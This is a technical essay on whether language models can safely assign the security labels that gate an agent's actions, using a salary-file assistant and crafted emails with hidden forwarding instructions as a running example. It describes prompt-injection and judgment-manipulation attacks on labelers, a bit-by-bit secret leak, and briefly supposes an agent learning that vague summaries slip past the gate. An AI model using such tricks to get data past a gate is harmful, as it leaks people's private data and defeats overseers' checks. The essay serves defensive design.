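The formal definition requires that if an attacker can't tell two possible values of the secret apart using one attack, they can't do so using any other. Someone who interferes with the program then learns no more than someone who only watches it.

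*Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm* (Kanniwadi and Myers, 2026) gives a one-line example of a violation, p := u × s, where s is secret, p is public and the attacker controls u. If u is 0, p reveals nothing about s, but the attacker can set u to 1 so that p equals s.

A model that labels email by its content can put Nora's assistant in the same position. Suppose the labeler marks Lena's ordinary messages untrusted, so the gate keeps the salary file in, but marks a message she has crafted as trusted, so the gate lets the file out. Lena has then changed the label, just as the attacker changed u. The condition allows no exceptions, so a labeler violates it even if only one crafted email in a thousand can fool it.

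A labeler can relax restrictions even when it gives data its first label, because a cautious gate treats unlabelled data as untrusted and confidential. Under that default, marking an email trusted endorses it, and marking a file public declassifies it.

The join rule leads to the same conclusion, because a verdict on Lena's email inherits the email's untrusted label. Garby and colleagues build this principle into a small programming language for agents. If untrusted data has influenced the point where a program endorses something, the endorsement has no effect and the result stays untrusted.

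### What endorsement requires

Strict robustness would forbid some useful programs, such as a shop that lets an untrusted customer choose which of two documents to buy. Myers and colleagues therefore allow a program to endorse the customer's choice explicitly. Their weaker condition, qualified robustness, treats an endorsed value as if it could be anything. The shop meets this condition because selling either document is acceptable. Endorsing Lena's whole email would mean accepting any instruction she might write.

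The attacker must also not control whether the endorsement happens. Myers and colleagues reject a program that uses an untrusted variable to determine whether to endorse a value that later triggers a release. A labeler has this flaw if it reads Lena's email and then decides whether to trust it.

Seip and colleagues apply the idea to agents. Suppose a user asks for a Python package that prints coloured text, and the agent finds the name "termcolor" in a forum post. The agent could ask a second model whether that is the right package. But an attacker could post a longer name that includes a claim to be the right package, and that claim could influence the second model's answer. Seip and colleagues therefore require the check to compare the value with an expectation formed without it, so that the value can only match or fail to match.

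Removing instructions from the text doesn't solve the problem, because untrusted content can sway a model's decision without telling it to do anything. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) describes this as "judgment manipulation". A labeler's answer has to depend on the text, since a salary table and a canteen menu need different labels. The labeler would be robust only if irrelevant changes to the text never altered the label, which nobody can currently guarantee for a language model.

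A further condition covers text that mixes an outsider's influence with somebody else's secrets. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) calls this condition transparent endorsement. A program may endorse information only if whoever provided it could have read it. In the paper's example of a sealed-bid auction, Bob submits "Alice's bid plus one" without seeing her bid. If the auctioneer endorses the result, Bob wins by the smallest possible margin.

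The assistant's draft reply to Lena raises the same concern. Her email influenced the draft, which contains salaries she is not allowed to read. A model might judge the draft polite and harmless and mark it trusted, which would satisfy the trusted-action policy and release the salaries. Transparent endorsement forbids marking the draft trusted, however harmless it looks.

A labeler that reads content doesn't always violate these conditions. If only Nora and Omar can edit the salary file, no outsider can influence what the labeler reads there. The labeler may still mislabel the file, but an outsider can't choose which wrong label it gives. This protection fails if Nora pastes in a paragraph from Lena, or if the attacker is an employee who can edit the file.

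### The labeler belongs to the trusted computing base

The trusted computing base consists of the components that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantee relies on them, whether or not they are reliable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* places the agent's model outside this base and makes no assumptions about its behaviour. It places the labels inside, along with the software that propagates and enforces them. When a language model writes the labels, the trusted base depends on a type of component that the design treats as unreliable.

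Other designs draw the boundary in a similar place:

- *APPA* (2026), an information-flow system for agents, counts the components that sanitise data, convert its labels or look up who has authority as part of the trusted computing base.
- *PerMIT* (2026) protects an agent's long-term memory with machine-checked proofs. They assume that an attacker controls the content of untrusted entries but not the labelling. If a model labels each entry by reading it, the attacker may control both, and the proofs no longer apply.
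- *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that anything that raises a value's trust level must be outside the language model's trust boundary and resist manipulation.

Security engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small enough to inspect. They can inspect a table that maps senders to labels, but not a language model. Replacing the model changes part of the base, so earlier tests no longer show that the system is safe.

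The base also has to withstand the agent itself. An agent could summarize the salary file, and a labeler could then read the summary as a new document. If the labeler can override the label that the summary inherited from the file, the agent's wording affects what the agent may do next. This could happen without an outside attacker, for example if the agent has learned that vague summaries pass the gate more often.

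### Making policy without authority

The text of the salary file doesn't show who may read it, so a model without access to that decision has to guess, as the models in the clinic study did.

Greater accuracy doesn't remove this problem. Suppose a model predicts Nora's choices perfectly and adds Omar to the list before she has considered whether to. The list is what she would have written, but she hasn't approved it and might reasonably object that it's already in force.

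In the formal scheme that Cecchetti and colleagues use, a confidentiality label represents its owner's authority to decide where the owner's secrets may go, and only code the owner trusts may remove it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* leaves policy to an authorised user, administrator or developer, and says that outside content must not expand permissions. If an outsider writes "share freely with partners" in a document and a model adds a reader because of it, the model breaks both rules.

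But people can delegate authority. Nora could decide that all payroll files are for HR and the finance director, and let a model identify payroll files. The model would then apply her policy, though its mistakes would still give people access she never intended. If she tells it only to "choose suitable readers", she has delegated the policy itself, perhaps without realising it. The risk is greatest when the model that labels the files is also the agent that handles them, because it can then loosen the limits on its own actions.

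### Exposure before labelling

A person who can't open a file until someone has classified it can't classify it by reading it. A model that labels data by reading its content has the same problem. The consequences for confidentiality differ from those for integrity.

A language model has to read data to label its sensitivity, so the labeling itself exposes confidential data to the model. If the model runs on another company's servers, an email about closing an office has already left the organisation by the time the model labels it "confidential", and logs may keep a copy. The label can restrict what happens to the email next, but it can't undo the transfer. The organisation therefore has to decide whether the model may read all its files before it knows what they contain. Running the model on the organisation's own machines avoids sending the data out, but the model still gains access to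 every file, including those that most employees can't open.

For integrity, reading the data can change the model's behaviour. If the assistant itself reads Lena's email to decide whether it is safe, any hidden instruction is already in the assistant's context. An "untrusted" label added afterwards makes the gate block consequential actions, but only if the model still labels the email correctly. A separate labeler keeps the text out of the assistant's context, although the instruction can still affect the labeler.

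A label can reveal confidential information because the labeler derives it from confidential content. If a label changes from "internal" to "merger" on the day a company receives an offer, anyone who can see the label learns about the offer. Garby and colleagues describe a related leak in CaMeL, another agent system that uses information-flow control. Whether CaMeL blocks an action can depend on a secret. Its software retries blocked runs without tracking what the retry reveals, so a program could extract the whole secret one bit at a time. Under the join rule, a label computed from a file should be as confidential as the file.

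Labels based on metadata avoid most of this exposure. So do rules that a model proposes after software has removed a page's text, as in most steps of SA-CUA. But neither method can recognise a salary table pasted into an ordinary public document, and catching such cases is a main reason to read content.

### People and rules make mistakes too

Defenders of model labelling can point out that the alternatives are also unreliable. Nora may mislabel a file, an administrator may write a policy that is too permissive, and rules can handle unfamiliar cases badly. *AgentTrust* (2026) tested ways of judging agents' actions. On a realistic set of new examples, hand-written rules were 48% accurate, compared with about 84% to 85% for a general-purpose model. The model had no such advantage on the kind of cases the rules were written for.

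This is a good reply to the problem of shared blind spots, because no available labeler is free of errors and the most accurate one may be a model. But it doesn't show that a model is the best labeler to pair with another model. On Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 5.8 effective votes and the nine models provided 2.2 on the same questions. A person or a rule that makes more mistakes than a model may still catch more of the agent's failures if those mistakes are on different cases from the agent's.

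The reply is weaker against the other problems. Reading untrusted content is risky for any labeler, because attackers can deceive people and can evade a content rule by changing the text. But if a rule checks only the sender's verified address, the body of the email can't affect the label. Nora has the authority to label the files, even though she may use it badly. She has usually also read them already, so asking her to label them often reveals nothing new to her.

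### A separate labeler has no tools

An agent can send messages and delete files, while a labeler can work in isolation, with no tools, no memory of earlier documents and only a few permitted answers. If Lena's email takes over such a labeler, the worst immediate result is a wrong label.

Isolation largely removes the integrity risk of exposure, because the agent no longer has to read a text to find out whether it is allowed to read it. It also limits what an attacker gains by influencing the labeler. But the labeler can still answer "trusted", and the gate acts on whatever answer it receives. If the label decides whether the salary file may leave, Lena only needs the labeler to give that answer.

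Isolation does not make two models' errors independent or give the labeler authority to decide who may read the file. The labeler must still receive the text, so its operator may learn what the file contains.

### An imperfect label may be better than none

Most companies have labelled little of their data, so the realistic alternative to a model is often no label. Whether a model improves on that depends on what the gate does with unlabelled files. If they can leave freely, a model with 75% recall stops three in four of the confidential files that would otherwise get out. If the gate holds them back, each confidential file the model marks public is a new leak.

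Microsoft's version of FIDES treats the output of unannotated tools as public and untrusted by default. A model that marks some of that output confidential can therefore only add protection, while a model that marks some of it trusted can only remove protection. Letting a model mark output trusted may still be worthwhile if the agent is otherwise too restricted to be useful, but the company running the agent then accepts more risk in exchange for more completed work.

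For labels that add protection, this is a strong reply to the problem of shared blind spots. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that correlated errors reduce the benefit of a second safeguard without removing it. In the example with p = 10% and r = 0.5, the labeler still cuts successful attacks from 10% to 5.5%.

The reply also answers part of the problem of influence. If a model can only tighten labels, an attacker who fools it can hide a sensitive file from the model or block harmless work, but can't make the gate more permissive than it would be without the model. Authority also matters less, because a company might reasonably let a model remove readers from a list until Nora has checked it, but never let it add one. The file is still exposed to the model, which has to read it before restricting it.

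## Designs that limit the damage of a wrong label

When an agent handles many items, even a small error rate per item can make at least one error likely. Suppose a labeler misses 2% of untrusted items, and Nora's assistant reads 50 emails from outsiders in one task. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a labeler that misses only about one item in 5,000. Real misses tend to cluster, for example on emails from one sender, so fewer tasks would contain a miss, but those tasks would contain several.

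Whether one untrusted email mislabeled as trusted does harm depends on the agent's design. If all 50 emails enter one context, the join keeps the context untrusted because the other 49 are correctly labeled untrusted, but an agent with an untrusted context can hardly act. FIDES keeps its agent useful by hiding untrusted text from the main model, so each email's label separately determines whether the main model reads it. The mislabeled email then enters a context that the gate still treats as trusted.

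### Let the model tighten labels but never loosen them

The simplest safeguard joins the model's label to the one that comes from the data's source:

final label = source label ⊔ model's label

The access-control list on the salary file names Nora and Omar. If a model calls the file public, the permitted readers are {Nora, Omar} ∩ everyone = {Nora, Omar}, so the mistake has no effect. If the model calls Lena's email trusted when it is already labeled untrusted, the combined label, untrusted ⊔ trusted, is still untrusted.

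This works only where the source label is right. If someone pastes the salary table into a handbook that anyone may read, the source label is too loose, and only the model can catch the mistake.

The drawback is extra restriction, because false alarms also accumulate. In Dobrovolskyi's document test, even the best commercial model flagged 22% of safe documents. At that rate, an agent that reads ten safe documents has a 92% chance of encountering at least one false alarm. The model also can't correct a label that is too strict.

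Some systems let a model loosen restrictions. FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), labels sensitive records by their origin. Before the agent writes anything out, a separate model call compares the proposed output with the protected records, and FlowSeal permits the release if the model classifies the two as unrelated. A single wrong classification can therefore leak private data, even if the origin labels are correct.

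### Set a ceiling on the model's label

A newly connected tool may have no source label to preserve. *APPA* handles such tools with "casts":

1. The tool's output enters the context with an unknown label, and the agent keeps working.
2. When the gate needs the missing label, for example because the agent wants to send the data out, it calls a cast. This is a registered component, possibly a classifier, that assigns a definite label.
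3. Software compares that label with a ceiling, the most permissive label an administrator allows this cast to give.
4. If the label is within the ceiling, the gate joins it to the context's label. Otherwise the gate blocks the action.

Suppose the ceiling for a new payroll tool is "HR staff and Omar, untrusted". If a model labels the tool's output "public", the gate rejects the label. But if the output contains notes that only Nora should read, the model could label them readable by all HR staff. That label is within the ceiling, so the gate would let the notes go to the whole department.

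*APPA* proves that casts never make the final label more permissive than their ceilings. It also proves that labelling this way is conservative, meaning that any action the gate permits would also pass if someone had labelled everything correctly in advance. The second proof assumes that the label the model chooses in each cast is at least as strict as the correct one. *APPA* acknowledges in its appendix that, without this assumption, a label that is too loose can pass a check it should fail.

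An administrator could make the assumption true by setting the ceiling at the level of the most sensitive item the tool might return. The model would then have little to decide, and harmless data would get the same restrictions as the private notes.

APPA also limits exceptions. When the gate blocks a call, a person, a rule or another model can approve it within bounds set beforehand. The approval covers only that call and leaves the data's label unchanged, so a mistaken approval releases one message rather than releasing data repeatedly, as a mistaken label could.

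### Have people review the labels first

Nobody can check the label on every email, but an administrator can check the label on every tool. In SEAGENT, the system from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, a language model drafts five labels per tool and people correct them before the agent runs. To see how good the drafts are, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 and human annotators label 80 tools independently:

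| Label | What it records | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Object | whether the tool acts on local files, outside services or physical devices | 1.00 |
| Action | whether it reads, writes or executes | 0.89 |
| Sensitivity | how much harm it could do | 0.77 |
| Privacy | whether its output may contain personal data | 0.87 |
| Integrity | whether its output may contain malicious text | 0.92 |
| All five pooled | | 0.95 |

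The pooled kappa is higher than the average of the five, 0.89. Pooling probably inflates it by making chance agreement look small, since a random guess among all 13 possible values would rarely match. The pooled kappa implies that the model and the annotators disagreed on roughly one label in twenty.

Agreement was lowest on sensitivity, and all four of SEAGENT's policies depend on that label. The annotators rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could lead to a phishing site, but o1 rated it low. One policy blocks any tool rated above low once unreviewed database content has influenced the agent. With o1's rating, that policy wouldn't apply, so SEAGENT would allow the tool unless another policy blocked it.

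With corrected labels, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 39% against an unprotected agent. But the labelling test didn't measure how many errors a reviewer would correct, because the annotators never saw the model's drafts. A reviewer might accept a wrong label if the draft looks plausible.

Reviewing the labels is practical here because 80 tools need only 400 labels, which then stay fixed. But the labels are coarse, since everything an email tool returns gets the same label, whoever wrote the email. People may also be tempted to loosen inconvenient labels. In one usability test, SEAGENT raised only two false alarms, both because it treated Wikipedia as unreviewed. The paper suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, although anyone can edit it.

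### Let either a rule or a model raise the flag

Suppose rules miss 20% of confidential files and a model misses 10%. If a file is treated as confidential when either one flags it, a confidential file gets through only when both miss it. If their errors are independent, that happens for 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% of confidential files. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, which is within the range measured between pairs of language models, 5.6% get through.

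False alarms nearly add up. If the rules wrongly flag 1% of harmless files and the model 3%, together they flag 1 − 0.99 × 0.97, or about 4%. For 10,000 files, 100 of them confidential:

| Labeler | Confidential files caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| Model | 90 | 297 | 23% |
| Either, independent misses | 98 | 393 | 20% |
| Either, correlated misses | 94 | 393 | 19% |

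Adding the rules to the model catches four to eight more files and raises 96 more false alarms.

Zafar and Nowaczyk recommended this kind of combination for personal data but did not test it. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026) tested one in *The Text Beside the Image*. They merged the findings of 13 detectors, including rules, small classifiers and language models, to replace names and other identifiers in four kinds of text.

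| Text | Words in people's names found | Ordinary words left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Medical reports | 99.98% | 87% |
| Court judgments | 99.6% | 85% |
| News and other genres | 93.5% | 93% |
| Email | 99.1% | 62% |

When the researchers required two detectors to agree instead of merging the detectors' results, recall on the emails fell from 99.1% to 83.1%, and the number of names left readable rose from 152 to 1,816.

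The answer key for the emails came from message headers, so some of the wrongly marked words may be real names that don't appear in any header. The false alarms would still be a serious problem for labelling whole documents. If more than a third of the ordinary words in email are flagged, almost every email contains a flagged word, and a labeler that restricted every such email would restrict nearly the whole mailbox.

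Each detector therefore needs a low false-alarm rate before its findings are combined with the others'. Three detectors tuned to the 0.1% limit in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* would together wrongly flag at most 0.3% of conversations for any one type of data.

### Check a value against an independent expectation

An agent sometimes needs a value that appears only in untrusted text, such as an address in an email. In SA-CUA, Seip and colleagues let the agent endorse such a value only after an independent check:

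1. An isolated model reads the text and returns a value of a fixed type, such as an email address or a date. The planning model can't see the value yet.
2. A component that never sees the value works out what to expect from trusted sources, such as the user's instruction, a contact book or official documentation.
3. Ordinary code compares the two. Only a match makes the value trusted and visible to the planning model.

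Suppose Nora asks the assistant to send a report to Omar, and an email in her inbox gives an address for him. Code compares that address with the one in her contact book, so a lookalike address fails the check. No simple format separates safe shell commands from dangerous ones, so software splits each command into its parts and checks every part.

*Kairos* applies a similar rule to the values that control an action, such as its recipient or the command it runs. The monitor treats these values as trusted only if it can derive them from values that are already trusted. It allows a request that sends public data to an address named in the user's task, but holds the same request if the address was found in an email.

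The check is only as reliable as its reference source. Seip and colleagues accept GitHub as a source, although outsiders can publish there, because some tasks would otherwise be impossible. Other values have no independent source. For example, often only the seller's description can confirm that a laptop meets a user's condition. SA-CUA also refuses requests such as "follow the instructions on screen" and asks the user to be more specific.

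### How much work still gets done

Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA on 185 tasks with planted attacks and 135 ordinary tasks, using two planning models. No attack succeeded. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6-Luna.

| Test | Unprotected agent: attacks that succeeded | Unprotected agent: tasks completed | SA-CUA: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection separate from the task | 7.1% | 97.6% | 100% |
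| Injection mixed into the task | 38.5% | 98.5% | 81.5% |
| False value in place of the right one | 38.5% | 60.3% | 69.2% |
| Ordinary desktop tasks (OSWorld) | – | 58.3% | 38.9% |
| Ordinary website tasks | – | 91.9% | 49.5% |

SA-CUA beat the unprotected agent on the false-value tasks because an agent that accepts the attacker's value usually fails the task too. On ordinary tasks, SA-CUA completed far fewer than the unprotected agent. With the other planning model, Qwen3.8-27B, it completed 30.6% of the OSWorld tasks, compared with 58.3% without protection. That test has only 36 tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the 99 website tasks show a similar loss. Several tasks required the agent to act on information it couldn't verify.

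SA-CUA also uses 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times with caching. It protects only integrity, so it could still post confidential information publicly.

*APPA* reports a smaller loss in task completion. The paper tests its system on 24 security tasks and on 20 office workflows written for the study, repeating each with several models and prompts. None of the 1,320 protected runs ended in a successful attack, and agents completed 64.2% to 76.7% of the security tasks and 87% to 91% of the office workflows. With enforcement off, agents completed 90.0% to 92.5% of the workflows, but 30.0% to 39.5% of the attacks succeeded.

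APPA completes so many tasks because it suggests permitted alternatives when it blocks the agent. One is a child branch, a temporary copy of the agent that reads restricted data, returns only certain fields and then ends. With GPT-5.6 Luna, removing the suggestions cut completion of the office workflows to 35.0%, and removing only child branches cut it to 56.5%. No attack succeeded in either case.

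The two zeros mean different things. SA-CUA's labels came from rules proposed by a language model, so its result reflects any labelling mistakes that model made. APPA's tests assume that people described the tools accurately, so they don't show what happens when a label is wrong.

### Label creep

Labels that only get stricter cause label creep, in which restrictions spread to data that doesn't need them. If Nora's assistant opens the salary file in the morning, it may be unable to confirm an interview time in the afternoon, even though the confirmation contains nothing about pay.

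Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how creep spreads through teams of agents. The simulation, which used no language model, counted the share of tool calls that brought in a sensitive label or ran under one. In one set of tests, five agents made 20 calls per task. When four of those calls brought in sensitive data, passing messages through a central coordinator raised the share by about five percentage points over an ideal layout, because the coordinator picked up labels from everything it relayed.

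Creep also fell when more agents shared the work, or when only certain agents handled the sensitive tools. But adding agents can create many more connections to monitor, and even the ideal layout left some creep. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need a way to relax labels.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sightline*, try to drop only the labels an output didn't earn. In model calls from open-source programs, they found that 12% to 14% of the inputs had no visible effect on the output. Their tool looks for such inputs in three steps:

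1. It runs a model once over the recorded prompt and output, and measures how much attention the output pays to each input.
2. A small classifier turns these measurements into a score for whether the output used the input. Attention alone isn't enough, because models attend to text they don't use.
3. Software drops the labels of inputs that score below a threshold.

The researchers set the threshold using examples in which the output used the input. They take one example from each of n groups, sort the scores, and choose the k-th lowest, where k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ and α is the miss rate they will accept. With 199 groups and α = 5%, k is 10, and a new case of the same kind has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the threshold.

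On AgentDojo, with α set to 5%, Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and had a miss rate of 3.9%. None of 34 attack calls got past a gate that used the reduced labels. With so few calls, the true rate of attack calls getting past the gate could still be as high as about 8%.

Sightline again uses a model's judgement in the gate, this time to loosen labels. Xu and colleagues prove that low attention to an input doesn't rule out an effect on the output. Their guarantee holds on average over cases that resemble the calibration examples, and an attacker can write an email unlike any of them. Three language models also supplied the reference answers that define a "used" input, although two of the researchers agreed with those answers fairly well on a sample.

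Misses also add up across inputs. If a task used 20 inputs, and each had a 3.9% chance of being missed independently of the others, the task would have a 55% chance of losing at least one label it needed. A cautious company could use the scores to show Nora why the gate blocked a message, and leave the decision to her.

### A design for the salary-file assistant

The parts of the following design come from existing systems, but nobody has tested them together.

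1. Ordinary code labels data by source. Every email body is untrusted, even Omar's. An email's permitted readers are the people on its address line. Files take their readers from their access-control lists. Anything with no source label is untrusted and readable only by Nora.
2. Rules and an isolated model scan files that many people may read, and can only remove readers. Nora can put them back. Skipping files that are already restricted avoids needless false alarms.
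3. An administrator reviews a model's draft labels for each tool.
4. The main model reads neither email bodies nor the salary file. A temporary branch reads each email and returns one of four categories: scheduling, pay question, invoice or other. Longer text, such as a draft reply, stays in a labelled variable. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) describes an agent that can send such a message without reading it.
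5. A message may go only to permitted readers of the data it draws on, and any address taken from an email body must match Nora's contact book. The one exception is a message that Nora approves in its exact form.

The fifth rule is stricter than the one in FIDES, so a wrong integrity label alone can't release the salary file. Nora can still share the file when she means to.

Suppose Lena emails the assistant to ask what the engineers earn and hides an instruction in the email to forward the salary file. A branch reads the email and returns the category "pay question". Lena can influence which category the branch returns, so every category must lead to an acceptable outcome. "Pay question" starts another branch, which reads the email and the salary file and drafts a reply. Only Nora may read the draft, so the gate won't send it to Lena. If the hidden instruction causes the branch to try to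 forward the file instead, the gate blocks that for the same reason. Neither the email nor the salary file enters the main model's context, so the assistant can still confirm an interview with someone else.

The gate also protects Omar's email about closing the Leeds office, although no model has classified it as confidential. Only Omar and Nora are on the email's address line, so the gate lets no one else see it.

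| Mistake | Result |
|---|---|
| The model labels the salary file public | none, because the access-control list still applies |
| The model calls Lena's email trustworthy | none, because the source label still applies |
| The branch puts Lena's email in the wrong category | an unsuitable draft, under the same sending rule |
| The model flags a blank application form | the form waits for Nora's approval |
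| Someone adds Lena to the salary file's access-control list | the gate may let the file go to her |
| The model misses a salary table pasted into a public handbook | the gate may let the table go to anyone |

The main drawback is that Nora has to approve every reply that draws on restricted data, and she may stop reading the requests carefully if there are too many. Safety depends on the labeler's recall only in the case of the pasted table. If the rules and the model together catch 90% of such tables, one in ten stays exposed until a person notices it.
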